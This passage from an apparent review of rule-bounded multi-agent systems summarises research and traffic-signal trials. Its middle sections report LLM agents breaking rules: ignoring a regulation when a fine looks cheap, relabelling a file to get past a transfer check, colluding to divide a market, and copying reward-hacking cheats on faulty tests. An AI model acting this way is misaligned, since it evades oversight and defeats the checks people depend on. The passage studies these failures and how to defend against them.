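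Soulé and colleagues' MOISE+MARL framework translates a MOISE+ specification into those terms. MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards at the same time. For each role, the designer writes a function that takes an agent's history and latest observation and returns the actions the role allows next.

The software can apply this function as a mask, which removes all other actions, or as a penalty, which leaves them available but reduces the reward. A setting called constraint hardness, from 0 to 1, mixes the two. At each step the software draws a random number and applies the mask if the number is below the hardness. Missions work through rewards alone. An agent earns a bonus when its history contains a sequence of events that the designer has linked to a goal.

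Suppose a heating agent in the role *waiting* gains 5 points of comfort by switching its heater on, but loses 8 points for breaking the rule against it. The net result is −3, so a trained agent will leave the heater off. On a freezing morning, when warmth is worth 12 points, the net result is +4 and the agent will break the rule. It also has to break the rule to discover the penalty. If it picks on or off at random in 10% of 10,000 training decisions, it will switch on wrongly about 500 times.

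An agent never breaks a rule with a hardness of 1. If the hardness is 0.99, an agent that decides once a minute would have about 14 chances a day to break the rule.

An agent trained with a mask that blocks forbidden actions never experiences their consequences, so it may well take those actions if an engineer removes the mask after training. The mask therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent runs.

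Soulé and colleagues tested the framework on four simulated tasks. For each task, they used the learning algorithm that had earned the most reward without an organisation, a choice that if anything favours the unconstrained agents. On three of the tasks, they also tried a version based on AGR, which has roles but no explicit goals.

| Task | Reward, no organisation | Reward, roles only | Reward, roles and missions | Violations, no organisation |
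|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators catching prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% |
| Cooking in a shared kitchen | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% |
| Running a warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% |
| Defending a computer network | 162.4 | | 188.9 | 12.2% |

With roles and missions, violations fell to zero on every task. But the hardness was 1, so the mask guaranteed this result whatever the agents had learned.

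The rewards are more informative. They rose by 12% to 23% with the full organisation, but by only 0.2% to 8% with roles alone. So restricting the agents did not lower their rewards, and most of the gain seems to have come from the missions, which gave them useful intermediate goals. Part of that gain could be an artefact, because training adds the mission bonuses to the reward and it isn't clear whether the reported totals include them.

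The study provides little evidence about penalties. Soulé and colleagues report violation rates of 7.1% in the kitchen and 7.8% in the warehouse at a hardness of 0. Agents with no organisation had exactly the same rates, so the figures probably come from the same runs, which had no penalties. They also acknowledge that they wrote the specifications to cover every observation an agent could make. How masked agents would cope with a situation their role doesn't address remains untested.

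### Rules in a prompt

A designer can also mask the actions of LLM agents by having a program check each action before carrying it out. Writing the rule into the prompt is easier, but the model may not follow it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The prompt included a state regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement and nothing else about enforcement, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

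The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Breaking the rule now saved $2,400 for certain, with a small chance of losing the same amount. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A weak penalty can make a prohibition seem like a fee that one may choose to pay, so mentioning a weak penalty may be worse than not mentioning any.

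Prompts can also work very well. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied a planning agent that holds a company's confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. The agent earns more by using an outside specialist than one inside the company, but the file may leave the company only with approval or, in some cases, after the agent has removed the sensitive parts. Each arrangement ran 384 times, on four models.

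| Arrangement | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt, plus the file's original permissions | 7 |
| Program that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Program that checks the file's original permissions | 0 |

The detailed prompt and the better of the two checking programs had equally good results. No agent given the prompt tried to break the rule. Agents tried in 51 of the runs with the program, which stopped them each time, and in 44 of those runs the agent went on to finish the job properly.

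All 22 failures of the other program occurred where an ordinary file conversion could change the file's label. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 found that the label blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and sent it out. Enforcement outside the agent is therefore only as reliable as the information it uses. If a heater's power switch relied on a record of roles that the room's agent could edit, the agent could give itself the *heating* role.

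The success of the detailed prompt may not carry over to harder cases. An agent that complied by asking for approval gave up only one point, earning 9 instead of 10. Each run also lasted at most six actions, so the agents had little opportunity to learn that breaking the rule earned more points.

### Firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules in a setting where breaking them was more profitable and the agents had many rounds to learn this. Two LLM agents ran competing firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes from round to round.

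The experiment builds on work by Lin and co-workers, in which the price of each of two products is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where *Q* is the firms' combined output of that product. Suppose firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If both firms compete in both products, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price settles at about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each instead makes only its cheaper product, at the most profitable output of 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Dividing the market is worth about $356 a round to each firm, and customers pay for it.

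Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt forbade them to collude, divide the market or restrict output. In the third, a separate program enforced rules set out in a "governance graph", a public file that lists each firm's possible standings and the permitted moves between them:

active → warning → fined → suspended,

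with routes back to "active" for firms that improve. After each round, a detector looked for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. A controller could then move a firm to a new standing, but only along a route in the file, and it logged every move. Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds. Otherwise the program never altered a firm's chosen output, so this was mostly enforcement rather than regimentation.

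As with the penalties for heaters, a fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the expected fine is more than the gain from breaking the rule. In the example, a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters collusion only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, the firm would have to expect to pay in at least about 20% of rounds.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

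| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level (0 = none, 4 = severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. The average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Outside enforcement lowered the average level for all six pairings.

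*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical companion paper with the same main title, argues that capable agents may treat natural-language rules as non-binding when the rules conflict with their goals, and that designers should therefore make compliance the most profitable choice. The market experiment fits this argument but does not isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under enforcement also received a new notice every round, with their current standing and advice to diversify, while the prompt-only firms saw the same text each time. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would show the effect of the notices alone.

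Another weakness is that the researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, which the detector also punished. Firms might have learned to stay under the detector's thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that fixed thresholds create an incentive to do this. They also leave markets with more than two firms, and firms that can talk to each other, for later work.

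Enforcement did not make the firms follow the rules willingly either. The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. That many breaches would be tolerable in a market but not in a power supply that must never exceed 60 kW.

### Cheating that spreads

The two firms discovered the benefits of collusion on their own, but agents in larger groups can also learn to break rules by watching others. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

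Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and found large differences between models:

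| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. The added sentence described how the check worked without permitting cheating, and many agents acted on that description instead of on the rule.

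Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat because an "accepted" label seems to act as permission and because the cheat shows them a method that works. Agents can still see the method after a rejection, even though they no longer have the permission.

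The habit could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%), so replacing agents between tasks might reduce this carry-over.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

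Every task in the study was a programming problem that agents could not pass honestly. They might have less reason to copy a cheat when an honest solution would also succeed. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a case from a less artificial setting, in which fraudulent mathematical proofs spread among agents through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

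### Limits that rely on peers

Several designs for bounded adaptation depend on agents making one another follow the rules. IRIT's approach needs every agent to cooperate, and the token rule for the heaters works only if every room follows it. Ostrom's principles include monitoring by the users themselves. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) cautions that designers cannot assume that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents, and calls for experiments to test them.

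Vaid's results suggest where such a design could fail. Suppose six rooms hold the role *heating*, and the other four are supposed to leave their heaters off but have no switch that enforces this. If each of the four breaks the rule 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 8%. At 44%, the rate among agents with a cheating neighbour, the chance is about 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because heating agents may behave quite differently from programming agents.

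Openness can make this worse. A public log of breaches and penalties helps members monitor one another, but they may also learn from it how to commit the breaches. Dochkina's best protocol has a similar risk. Each agent reads the finished work of those before it, which made the protocol effective but would also expose later agents to an earlier agent's cheat.

Peers can still reduce cheating if they speak up early. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% did when the record had labelled it as accepted. With one cheater and an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent left in the shared record instead of the chat had almost no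 effect.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a chance to warn the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that. For the heaters, a designer could let rooms check one another's reports of how cold they are, but the 60 kW limit should not depend on how many of those reports are honest.

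### What comes from the agents and what from the rules

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tried to separate these two sources by experiment. They built a simulated settlement whose agents draw water, mine ore and haul goods. A program outside the agents, which they call the institution, checks every attempted action against the actual state of the world. It either records the action permanently or refuses it and gives a reason.

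Before the experiments, they named five properties that the institution should preserve:

- there is only one accepted history;
- the institution refuses every invalid action with a stated reason;
- an agent's duties can be recovered from the record alone;
- the institution never accepts the same work twice;
- it never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The researchers then interfered with the agents in several ways, and all five properties held throughout. When they removed the filter on what agents remembered, the agents stored about 54 times as many beliefs, and the number of actions the institution accepted fell by two-thirds. Agents that were shut down in the middle of a task and restarted recovered their duties from the record. Replacing the original agents, which ran on fixed programs, with an LLM produced far more activity and fewer pointless retries. Finally, the researchers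 gave agents a report of a batch of ore that did not exist. Agents set to trust the source tried to act on it roughly 900 times per run, and the institution refused every attempt.

In this settlement, the institution kept the record valid by blocking bad actions, but the amount of useful work still depended on the agents. Agents set to distrust the source of the false report wasted no effort on it.

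The institution can be unreliable too. In separate experiments, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed how a tribunal handled evidence about sabotage in the mine. One version recorded the reading that each alarming reading had replaced, so the tribunal could tell a sudden change from an old problem and examine it more closely. This reduced the number of innocent agents the tribunal blamed from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts.

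A sceptic could say the five properties held because the researchers programmed them to hold. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, but still need to find out whether they do so under load. This reply is fair for the properties that the experiments put under load, such as the refusal of invalid actions, but not for the rejection of false claims of completion. All 2,581 of the LLM agents' claims to have finished a duty were true, so that check had nothing to reject. The LLM tests also used only one model, with three runs per condition.

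A larger gap is that Marsden and colleagues confused, restarted, replaced and misled their agents but never rewarded them for getting round the institution. The file-transfer and market experiments gave agents a reason to break the rules, but neither trained them against the enforcement over a long period. A researcher could do this with the heaters by rewarding simulated agents only for warm rooms, training them for many winters and looking for overloads that the switches should have prevented. An agent might learn, for example, that its switch opens a second late when its role passes to another room, and repeatedly give up the role to get the extra second of heat.

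## Evidence from city traffic signals

Most results so far come from simulations or from language models on invented tasks. Traffic signals allow a test on real streets. Each junction can decide for itself which street gets a green light, and each decision affects nearby junctions by releasing cars towards them.

Some rules must hold however a junction's signals adapt. Two streets whose traffic would collide must never have a green light at the same time. After one street's light turns red, its last cars need time, usually 3 to 8 seconds, to clear the junction before another street's light turns green. A green light must last for a minimum time. Nobody should wait too long, because long red lights tempt people to cross on red.

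Engineers usually work out signal timings in advance, for typical traffic at different times of day. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, argue that real traffic never exactly matches the typical pattern, so green lights are often too long or too short. Computing the best timings for a whole network takes too long to do while the traffic is moving, so they propose that each junction should instead make a good decision from what it can currently sense.

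### A priority index and an override

The idea came from pedestrians. When two crowds meet at a narrow passage, the direction of flow switches back and forth, as pressure builds up on whichever side is waiting. Lämmer and Helbing's signals calculate a similar pressure for each street *i*, called the priority index:

πᵢ = nᵢ / (pᵢ + τᵢ + gᵢ).

Here *nᵢ* is the predicted number of vehicles served before the street's queue clears, including those about to arrive, and *gᵢ* is the green time they need. *τᵢ* is the clearance time remaining before the street can turn green. The penalty *pᵢ* applies only to streets that are not being served and represents the delay from interrupting the current street, averaged over that street's vehicles.

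The index is therefore the number of vehicles served per second, and the junction serves the street with the highest value. A group of cars raises *nᵢ* as it comes into range, so the light can turn green in time for the group to pass without stopping. This lets green waves form along a road without any junction planning them.

The weakness of this rule is that a wide street empties faster than a narrow one, so it can keep winning while the narrow street waits. Lämmer and Helbing therefore add a stabilising rule. It puts a street on a priority list once the expected number of vehicles reaches

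n_crit = QT (T_max − z) / (T_max − T),

where *Q* is the street's average arrival rate, *T* is the desired interval between services and *T_max* is the longest acceptable one. The current interval, *z*, runs from the moment the street last turned red to the moment its queue would clear if it were served next. The threshold falls as *z* grows and reaches zero at *T_max*, when even an empty street qualifies. While there is any street on the list, the junction ignores the priority index and serves the list in order.

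### One junction with numbers

Lämmer and Helbing's test junction has four streets, only one of which can be green at a time. Main streets A and C release one car per second, and side streets B and D release one every two seconds. Each change of lights takes 5 seconds, *T* is 120 seconds and *T_max* is 180.

Suppose A is green with six cars still to pass, B has been red for 84 seconds, and D is empty. The car counts are invented.

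| Moment | A | B | C | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cars left on A | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/(5 + 5 + 8) = 0.22 | 20/(5 + 5 + 20) = 0.67 | A |
| 6 seconds later, A is clear | 0 | 4/(5 + 8) = 0.31 | 20/(5 + 20) = 0.80 | C |
| 25 seconds later, C is clear | 10/(5 + 10) = 0.67 | 5/(5 + 10) = 0.33 | 0 | A |

On priority alone, B would lose again. It releases only one car every two seconds, so its index can never reach 0.5, a level a main street reaches with five cars. Once the current queue has cleared, five cars on a main street therefore outrank a side-street queue of any length.

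The stabilising rule prevents this. When C clears, B has been red for 115 seconds and would need 5 seconds to turn green and 10 to clear its five cars, so *z* is 130. On average, 180 cars an hour arrive on B, which is 6 in 120 seconds. The threshold is

6 × (180 − 130) / (180 − 120) = 5,

and B has five cars, so it goes on the list and gets the green light. It can't keep it indefinitely. If 900 cars an hour arrive on each main street, the formulas allow B about 15 seconds of green before the junction moves on, whether or not the queue has cleared.

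Lämmer and Helbing show that their method should keep queues from growing without limit whenever a fixed timetable with a cycle of length *T* could. At this junction, that means up to 1,140 cars an hour on each main street. They also state that every street is always served within *T_max*. That claim seems too strong, because their derivation assumes that a street is served as soon as it qualifies, but a street that joins the list behind two others has to wait for both.

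### What the simulations found

Lämmer and Helbing give an example of the problem that the ten heaters posed at the start, where parts that work well separately fail together. A junction that always empties one queue before switching to the next can work well alone, but if two such junctions are connected by a road in each direction, the queues can grow without limit. Each junction keeps its light green for a street that has already emptied, while the cars it could be serving wait at the other junction. With the stabilising rule, the same two junctions served every street within 120 seconds.

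The tests also provide evidence on whether constraints reduce performance. At a single junction, the priority index alone outperformed a fixed timetable in light traffic, but queues grew out of control once traffic needed more than about 60% of the junction's capacity. The stabilising rule alone prevented this runaway growth at every traffic level but produced longer queues than the timetable. Together they produced shorter queues than the timetable at every level tested. The stabilising rule therefore improved performance when it applied only to neglected streets, although it reduced performance when it controlled every decision.

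They then simulated 81 junctions in an irregular grid. Their method again gave shorter queues than the timetable until total inflow reached 18,700 vehicles an hour, when some junctions were full and neither method could cope. The intervals between green lights clustered at multiples of about 18 seconds, though nobody had programmed them to. The comparison of queues favours their method, because the timetable started each junction's cycle at a random moment, whereas a traffic engineer would have coordinated the cycles.

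The published method also needed changes before a city could use it, partly because real junctions often let several compatible streams move at once. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel (2019), in *Adaptive traffic signal control for real-world scenarios in agent-based transport simulations*, added this feature, along with separate lanes and minimum green times, and tested the method in a simulation of the German city of Cottbus. Delays were significantly lower than with fixed timings. In a smaller test, they doubled the traffic for ten minutes, to 140% of what the junction could carry, and the signals settled into a regular 60-second cycle, because under overload the stabilising rule takes over completely and the self-organised junction behaves as if it had fixed timings.

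*Evaluation of a Self-organized Traffic Light Policy* uses data from a complex real junction and finds that the method might drastically reduce queues and waiting times, but describes this assessment as preliminary. Thunig and colleagues mention a successful field trial of an extended version at two junctions in Dresden.

### The Lucerne pilot

In January 2020, the Swiss city of Lucerne tried a later version of the method at two neighbouring junctions on Tribschenstrasse. The street carries about 18,000 vehicles and 700 scheduled buses a day, and is near a bus depot. Giving priority to so many buses had sometimes made pedestrians wait a very long time.

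The system no longer uses the 2008 index. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt*, describe a program that generates about 10,000 possible signal sequences every second. The program scores each sequence by a weighted sum of the waits and stops that sequence would cause over the next two minutes, and follows the best one until it finds a better one. The two junctions send each other forecasts of arriving vehicles and report how much room they have for more.

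The city of Lucerne asked ETH Zurich to compare Selbst-Steuerung ("self-control") with the existing controller, VS-PLUS, which already used if-then rules to adjust its timings to traffic. Each controller ran for one week. *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas, 2020) found that traffic was very similar in the two weeks and that average waits were shorter under Selbst-Steuerung for everyone measured. The city's own short report, *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (Stadt Luzern, 2020), gives figures for each junction.

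| Average wait | Junction with Kellerstrasse | Junction with Werkhofstrasse | Both junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 31 → 22 s | 35 → 34 s | 35 → 30 s |
| Buses | 4 → 3 s | 12 → 6 s | 6 → 4 s |
| Cars | 35 → 29 s | 37 → 23 s | 35 → 27 s |

The combined figures for pedestrians seem inconsistent with those for the separate junctions, since the combined average before the change is as high as the average at the worse junction. The drop in long waits is clearer, with 75% fewer pedestrians waiting more than a minute, according to Karrer and colleagues. ETH also counted 26% fewer abrupt stops by drivers whose light turned red just as they arrived.

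The old controller was a good one, so this is a harder test than a comparison with a fixed timetable. But some of the improvement may have come from better sensing. The city had 45 vehicle detectors at the two junctions and added nine for the new system, some as far as 180 metres before the stop line. The old controller might also have done better with earlier warning of approaching traffic. Each system was tested for one week, within a single month, at two junctions, which isn't enough to show how the method would perform across a whole city centre. Karrer and colleagues say that busier and more central sites still need testing.

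The evaluation was not fully independent either. Lämmer co-founded Lumisera, which now develops the system and which swiss.tech's *Less waiting at traffic lights* describes as an ETH spin-off. Genser, the lead author of ETH's evaluation, co-wrote the 2021 article with Lumisera's two founders. Even so, ETH's figures are lower than those published elsewhere. Citing Lumisera's website, swiss.tech reports waits "up to 35% shorter" for pedestrians, while ETH's averages work out at 14% shorter for the two junctions together and 29% shorter at the better one.

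Lucerne kept the system. Pedestrians' waits at Werkhofstrasse had barely changed during the test, but Stadt Luzern reports, without giving a figure, that later adjustments clearly shortened them.

### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a larger deployment of the same general idea. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) treats a junction like a workshop machine that handles one job at a time. The jobs are clusters of vehicles, either queues or moving groups. A computer at each junction looks for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay, and can revise its schedule every second.

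Suppose the main street is green, two cars are waiting on the side street, and ten more are approaching on the main street. Cars pass at one every two seconds and each change of lights takes 5 seconds. The total delay, in car-seconds, depends on how far away the ten cars are:

| The ten cars arrive in | Side street first | Main street first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 30 | 74 |
| 6 seconds | 90 | 62 |

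The junction should let the two cars go if there are 12 seconds to spare, but make them wait if there are only 6. A sensor 50 metres up the road gives less than 4 seconds' warning at 50 km/h, so a junction that relied on it would detect no traffic on the main street and switch at the wrong moment.

Surtrac avoids this by having each junction send its neighbours a forecast of the cars it is about to release. The neighbours combine this forecast with their own sensor readings and send out their own forecasts, so information travels further than one block even though junctions exchange data only with their direct neighbours.

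Finding a good order quickly is harder with more clusters. Ten clusters on each of two streets can cross the intersection in 184,756 different orders. Surtrac groups partial schedules that have served the same clusters and ended on the same street, and keeps only the schedule with the least delay from each group. It then needs at most 2² × 11 × 11 = 484 steps, by Smith and colleagues' formula. The order it finds is close to optimal but not always optimal.

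The forecasts assume that neighbouring junctions will stick to their schedules. When they don't, two junctions can keep revising their plans in response to each other, much like the two overloaded agents that kept sending their work to the same idle one. Smith and colleagues call this "nervousness" and added a mechanism to damp it. Another mechanism changes the lights early when a short road is about to fill up and block the junction behind it.

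The first trial covered nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. The researchers drove twelve set routes through the area repeatedly, in March 2012 under the old signals and in June under Surtrac.

| Improvement | Travel time | Speed | Stops | Waiting time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 34% | 29% | 48% | 24% |
| Midday | 33% | 49% | 53% | 50% | 29% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 27% | 9% | 36% | 18% |
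| Evening | 18% | 28% | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| Overall | 26% | 34% | 31% | 41% | 21% |

These are large effects, but they rest on only three or four runs per period under each system, carried out by Surtrac's developers three months apart. The emissions figures are estimates from a model of fuel use. Surtrac gained most at midday, when the old signals were easier to improve on because eight of the nine junctions lacked the coordinated plans they used in the rush hours. In every period except midday, four of the twelve routes got worse, which the averages don't show.

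Barlow, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*, reported similar gains at nine more junctions. A later evaluation, for which the Carnegie Mellon team helped to collect data, compared traffic at 23 junctions with Surtrac switched on and off. The results were more mixed. Cars stopped significantly less often, and travel times became more reliable. Westbound rush-hour travel times improved on the two main roads, Baum Boulevard and Centre Avenue. On Centre Avenue, speeds rose in the rush hours but fell significantly at midday, the period with the best results in the original pilot.

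How much a city gains from adaptive signals depends partly on what they replace. Field trials in Hamburg and Bremerhaven tested another kind of adaptive control, in which a model coordinated the whole network. Engineers found only small advantages over local rule-based signals, and only at some times of day. That baseline is closer to Lucerne's than to East Liberty's, which makes Lucerne's results more impressive but also more in need of replication.

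### The pedestrians Surtrac left out

Pedestrians in Pittsburgh complained of long waits at Surtrac's junctions. The pilot could not have revealed this problem because all its measurements came from cars. The scheduler ranked schedules only by vehicle delay, so long waits for pedestrians did not count against a schedule.

The example above can show the same effect. With the ten cars 6 seconds away, serving the main street first causes 62 car-seconds of delay and serving the side street first causes 90, so Surtrac's objective favours the main street. Now suppose ten people are waiting to cross the main street and need 15 seconds of green. Counting their delay as well as the drivers', with one person per car, serving the main street first causes 372 person-seconds of delay and serving the side street first causes 250. It is now better to serve the side street first, but a scheduler that counts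 only vehicles would still choose the main street, even with a perfect search.

In 2013 Smith and colleagues listed priority for buses and better service for pedestrians who press the button among the improvements under way. The US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* describes a later project to upgrade the Pittsburgh system with "pedestrian friendly extensions" and remote monitoring. According to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022), Pittsburgh planned to equip nearly 150 junctions with the technology, partly to keep buses from idling.

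Designers can account for pedestrians by including their waiting time as a weighted term in the objective or by setting a maximum wait. Both methods were used in Lucerne. With a weight, a long enough line of cars can still take priority over a single pedestrian, whereas a maximum limits that pedestrian's wait regardless of the traffic. The choice resembles Ghoroghi's question of which rules to entrench, because pedestrians have no part in the negotiations between junctions.

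### Organic Traffic Control

Lämmer and Helbing's junctions follow a fixed formula and Surtrac's recalculate a schedule from scratch, but those in Organic Traffic Control learn. Schmeck used this German project to illustrate degrees of self-organisation. Each junction has an observer and a learning controller on top of an ordinary signal controller, an example of the observer/controller architecture.

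The learning happens on two levels, as in Richter's controller. On the lower level, a rule might give the main streets 35 seconds of green and the side streets 15 when the main streets carry 900 cars an hour and the side streets 180. The junction scores each rule by the delays that follow.

If a football match sends 600 cars an hour down a side street and none of the junction's rules fits, the junction uses the closest match while the upper level, an evolutionary algorithm, searches for better timings in a traffic simulator. Neighbouring junctions can also adopt a common cycle and stagger their green lights to form a green wave.

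The project's results come from simulation, including models of real junctions in Hamburg. They support the claim that a junction in a simulated city can learn better timings than a fixed plan provides. They are weaker evidence that testing timings in a simulator first would protect real drivers. When the street is also simulated, it can be nearly identical to the simulator that screens the timings, which is a closer match than any real street would be.

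### Where the limits sat

All of these designs separate the choice of which street to serve from the rules that keep the junction safe.

| System | Limits that the choice cannot override | Limits that can give way | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lämmer and Helbing | Clearance times | Longest interval between services, if several streets are overdue | In simulation |
| Lucerne | Clearance times and other conditions on which lights may be green together | Ordered rules, such as green for pedestrians within 60 seconds | On the street |
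| Surtrac | Clearance times, minimum and maximum greens | Vehicle delay, which it minimises | On the street |
| Organic Traffic Control | Clearance times and minimum greens | Vehicle delay, which it learns to reduce | In simulation |

In Lucerne, the optimising program runs on a separate computer and sends its chosen signals to the existing controller. The controller checks them before changing any lights, much like the Augsburg group's result checker, and switches to a fixed timetable if the program fails. Karrer and colleagues note that the algorithm is a black box to the city that operates it, but the city can still read and change the conditions, weights and rules.

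Higher-priority rules can override the 60-second limit for pedestrians. The program applies its rules in order, each only if the rules above it allow it. A rule that holds the green for an approaching bus could rank above the pedestrian limit. The city sets the order, so it decides in advance how to resolve the kind of conflict that Ghoroghi leaves open.

In Pittsburgh the old signal controller also kept enforcing its limits, but the installers changed some of them. Smith and colleagues lengthened the maximum green to give Surtrac more room to adapt. A longer green for one street can mean a longer red for anyone waiting to cross it. So a controller can enforce a limit perfectly and still not protect the people it should, if whoever set the limit considered only part of the traffic.

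None of the four trials uses an explicit model of roles and norms. Lucerne's list of rules is the closest, because people can read and reorder it, but it governs lights and has no roles that a junction could take up or hand over. Junctions have little use for roles, since each has the same job and cannot swap places with another. These trials therefore provide good evidence that local decisions can work within enforced limits, but almost no evidence about organisations like those specified in MOISE+.

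These studies are better evidence about performance than about safety. Neither ETH's evaluation nor the East Liberty pilot counted accidents, and two weeks at two junctions would have been far too short to detect a change in the accident rate. Confidence that conflicting lights never turn green together comes from the design of the controllers, which already prevented this before any of these systems were introduced.

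## Evidence from ambient intelligence

Ambient intelligence means building sensors and computing into everyday places, such as homes, care homes and streets, so that the places respond to the people in them. People may stay in a building all day or live there, whereas a driver passes through a junction in a minute or two.

Agents also join and leave more often than in traffic control. A junction keeps the same lights for years, while a phone joins a building's network when its owner walks in and drops out when the battery dies. Users also want different things. Every driver wants a shorter wait, but two people who share an office may want it at 19°C and 23°C, and setting it to 21°C might please neither.

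The limits therefore include some that a junction hardly needs. Agents have to keep personal information private and rooms comfortable, and occupants need a right to override them, so that someone who is cold can turn up the heating whatever the agents have agreed. These limits are harder to check than a clearance time or whether ten heaters are drawing 62 kW. For example, no meter can detect that a stranger has learned when a flat is empty.

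### Phones and displays at the Vienna marathon

SAPERE, an EU-funded project, took its method of coordinating devices from chemistry and insect trails. As Zambonelli, Omicini and colleagues (2015) explain in *Developing Pervasive Multi-Agent Systems with Nature-Inspired Coordination*, every agent publishes a short description of itself and keeps it up to date. A thermometer's description might give its type, its accuracy and the current temperature. Four rules, which the project calls eco-laws, then act on the descriptions:

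- Bonding links two descriptions when one requests something the other offers. An agent that publishes "temperature = ?" can then read the thermometer.
- Spreading copies a description to neighbouring devices, and the agent can limit how many hops it travels.
- Aggregation combines descriptions, for instance by finding the highest temperature.
- Decay deletes a description when its time runs out.

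Together these rules can guide people much as scent guides ants. A display spreads a description that carries a count of the hops it has travelled, and each device keeps the lowest count it receives. A visitor's phone can then lead its owner to the display by following the falling counts. If a corridor closes, the counts change and the phone suggests another route.

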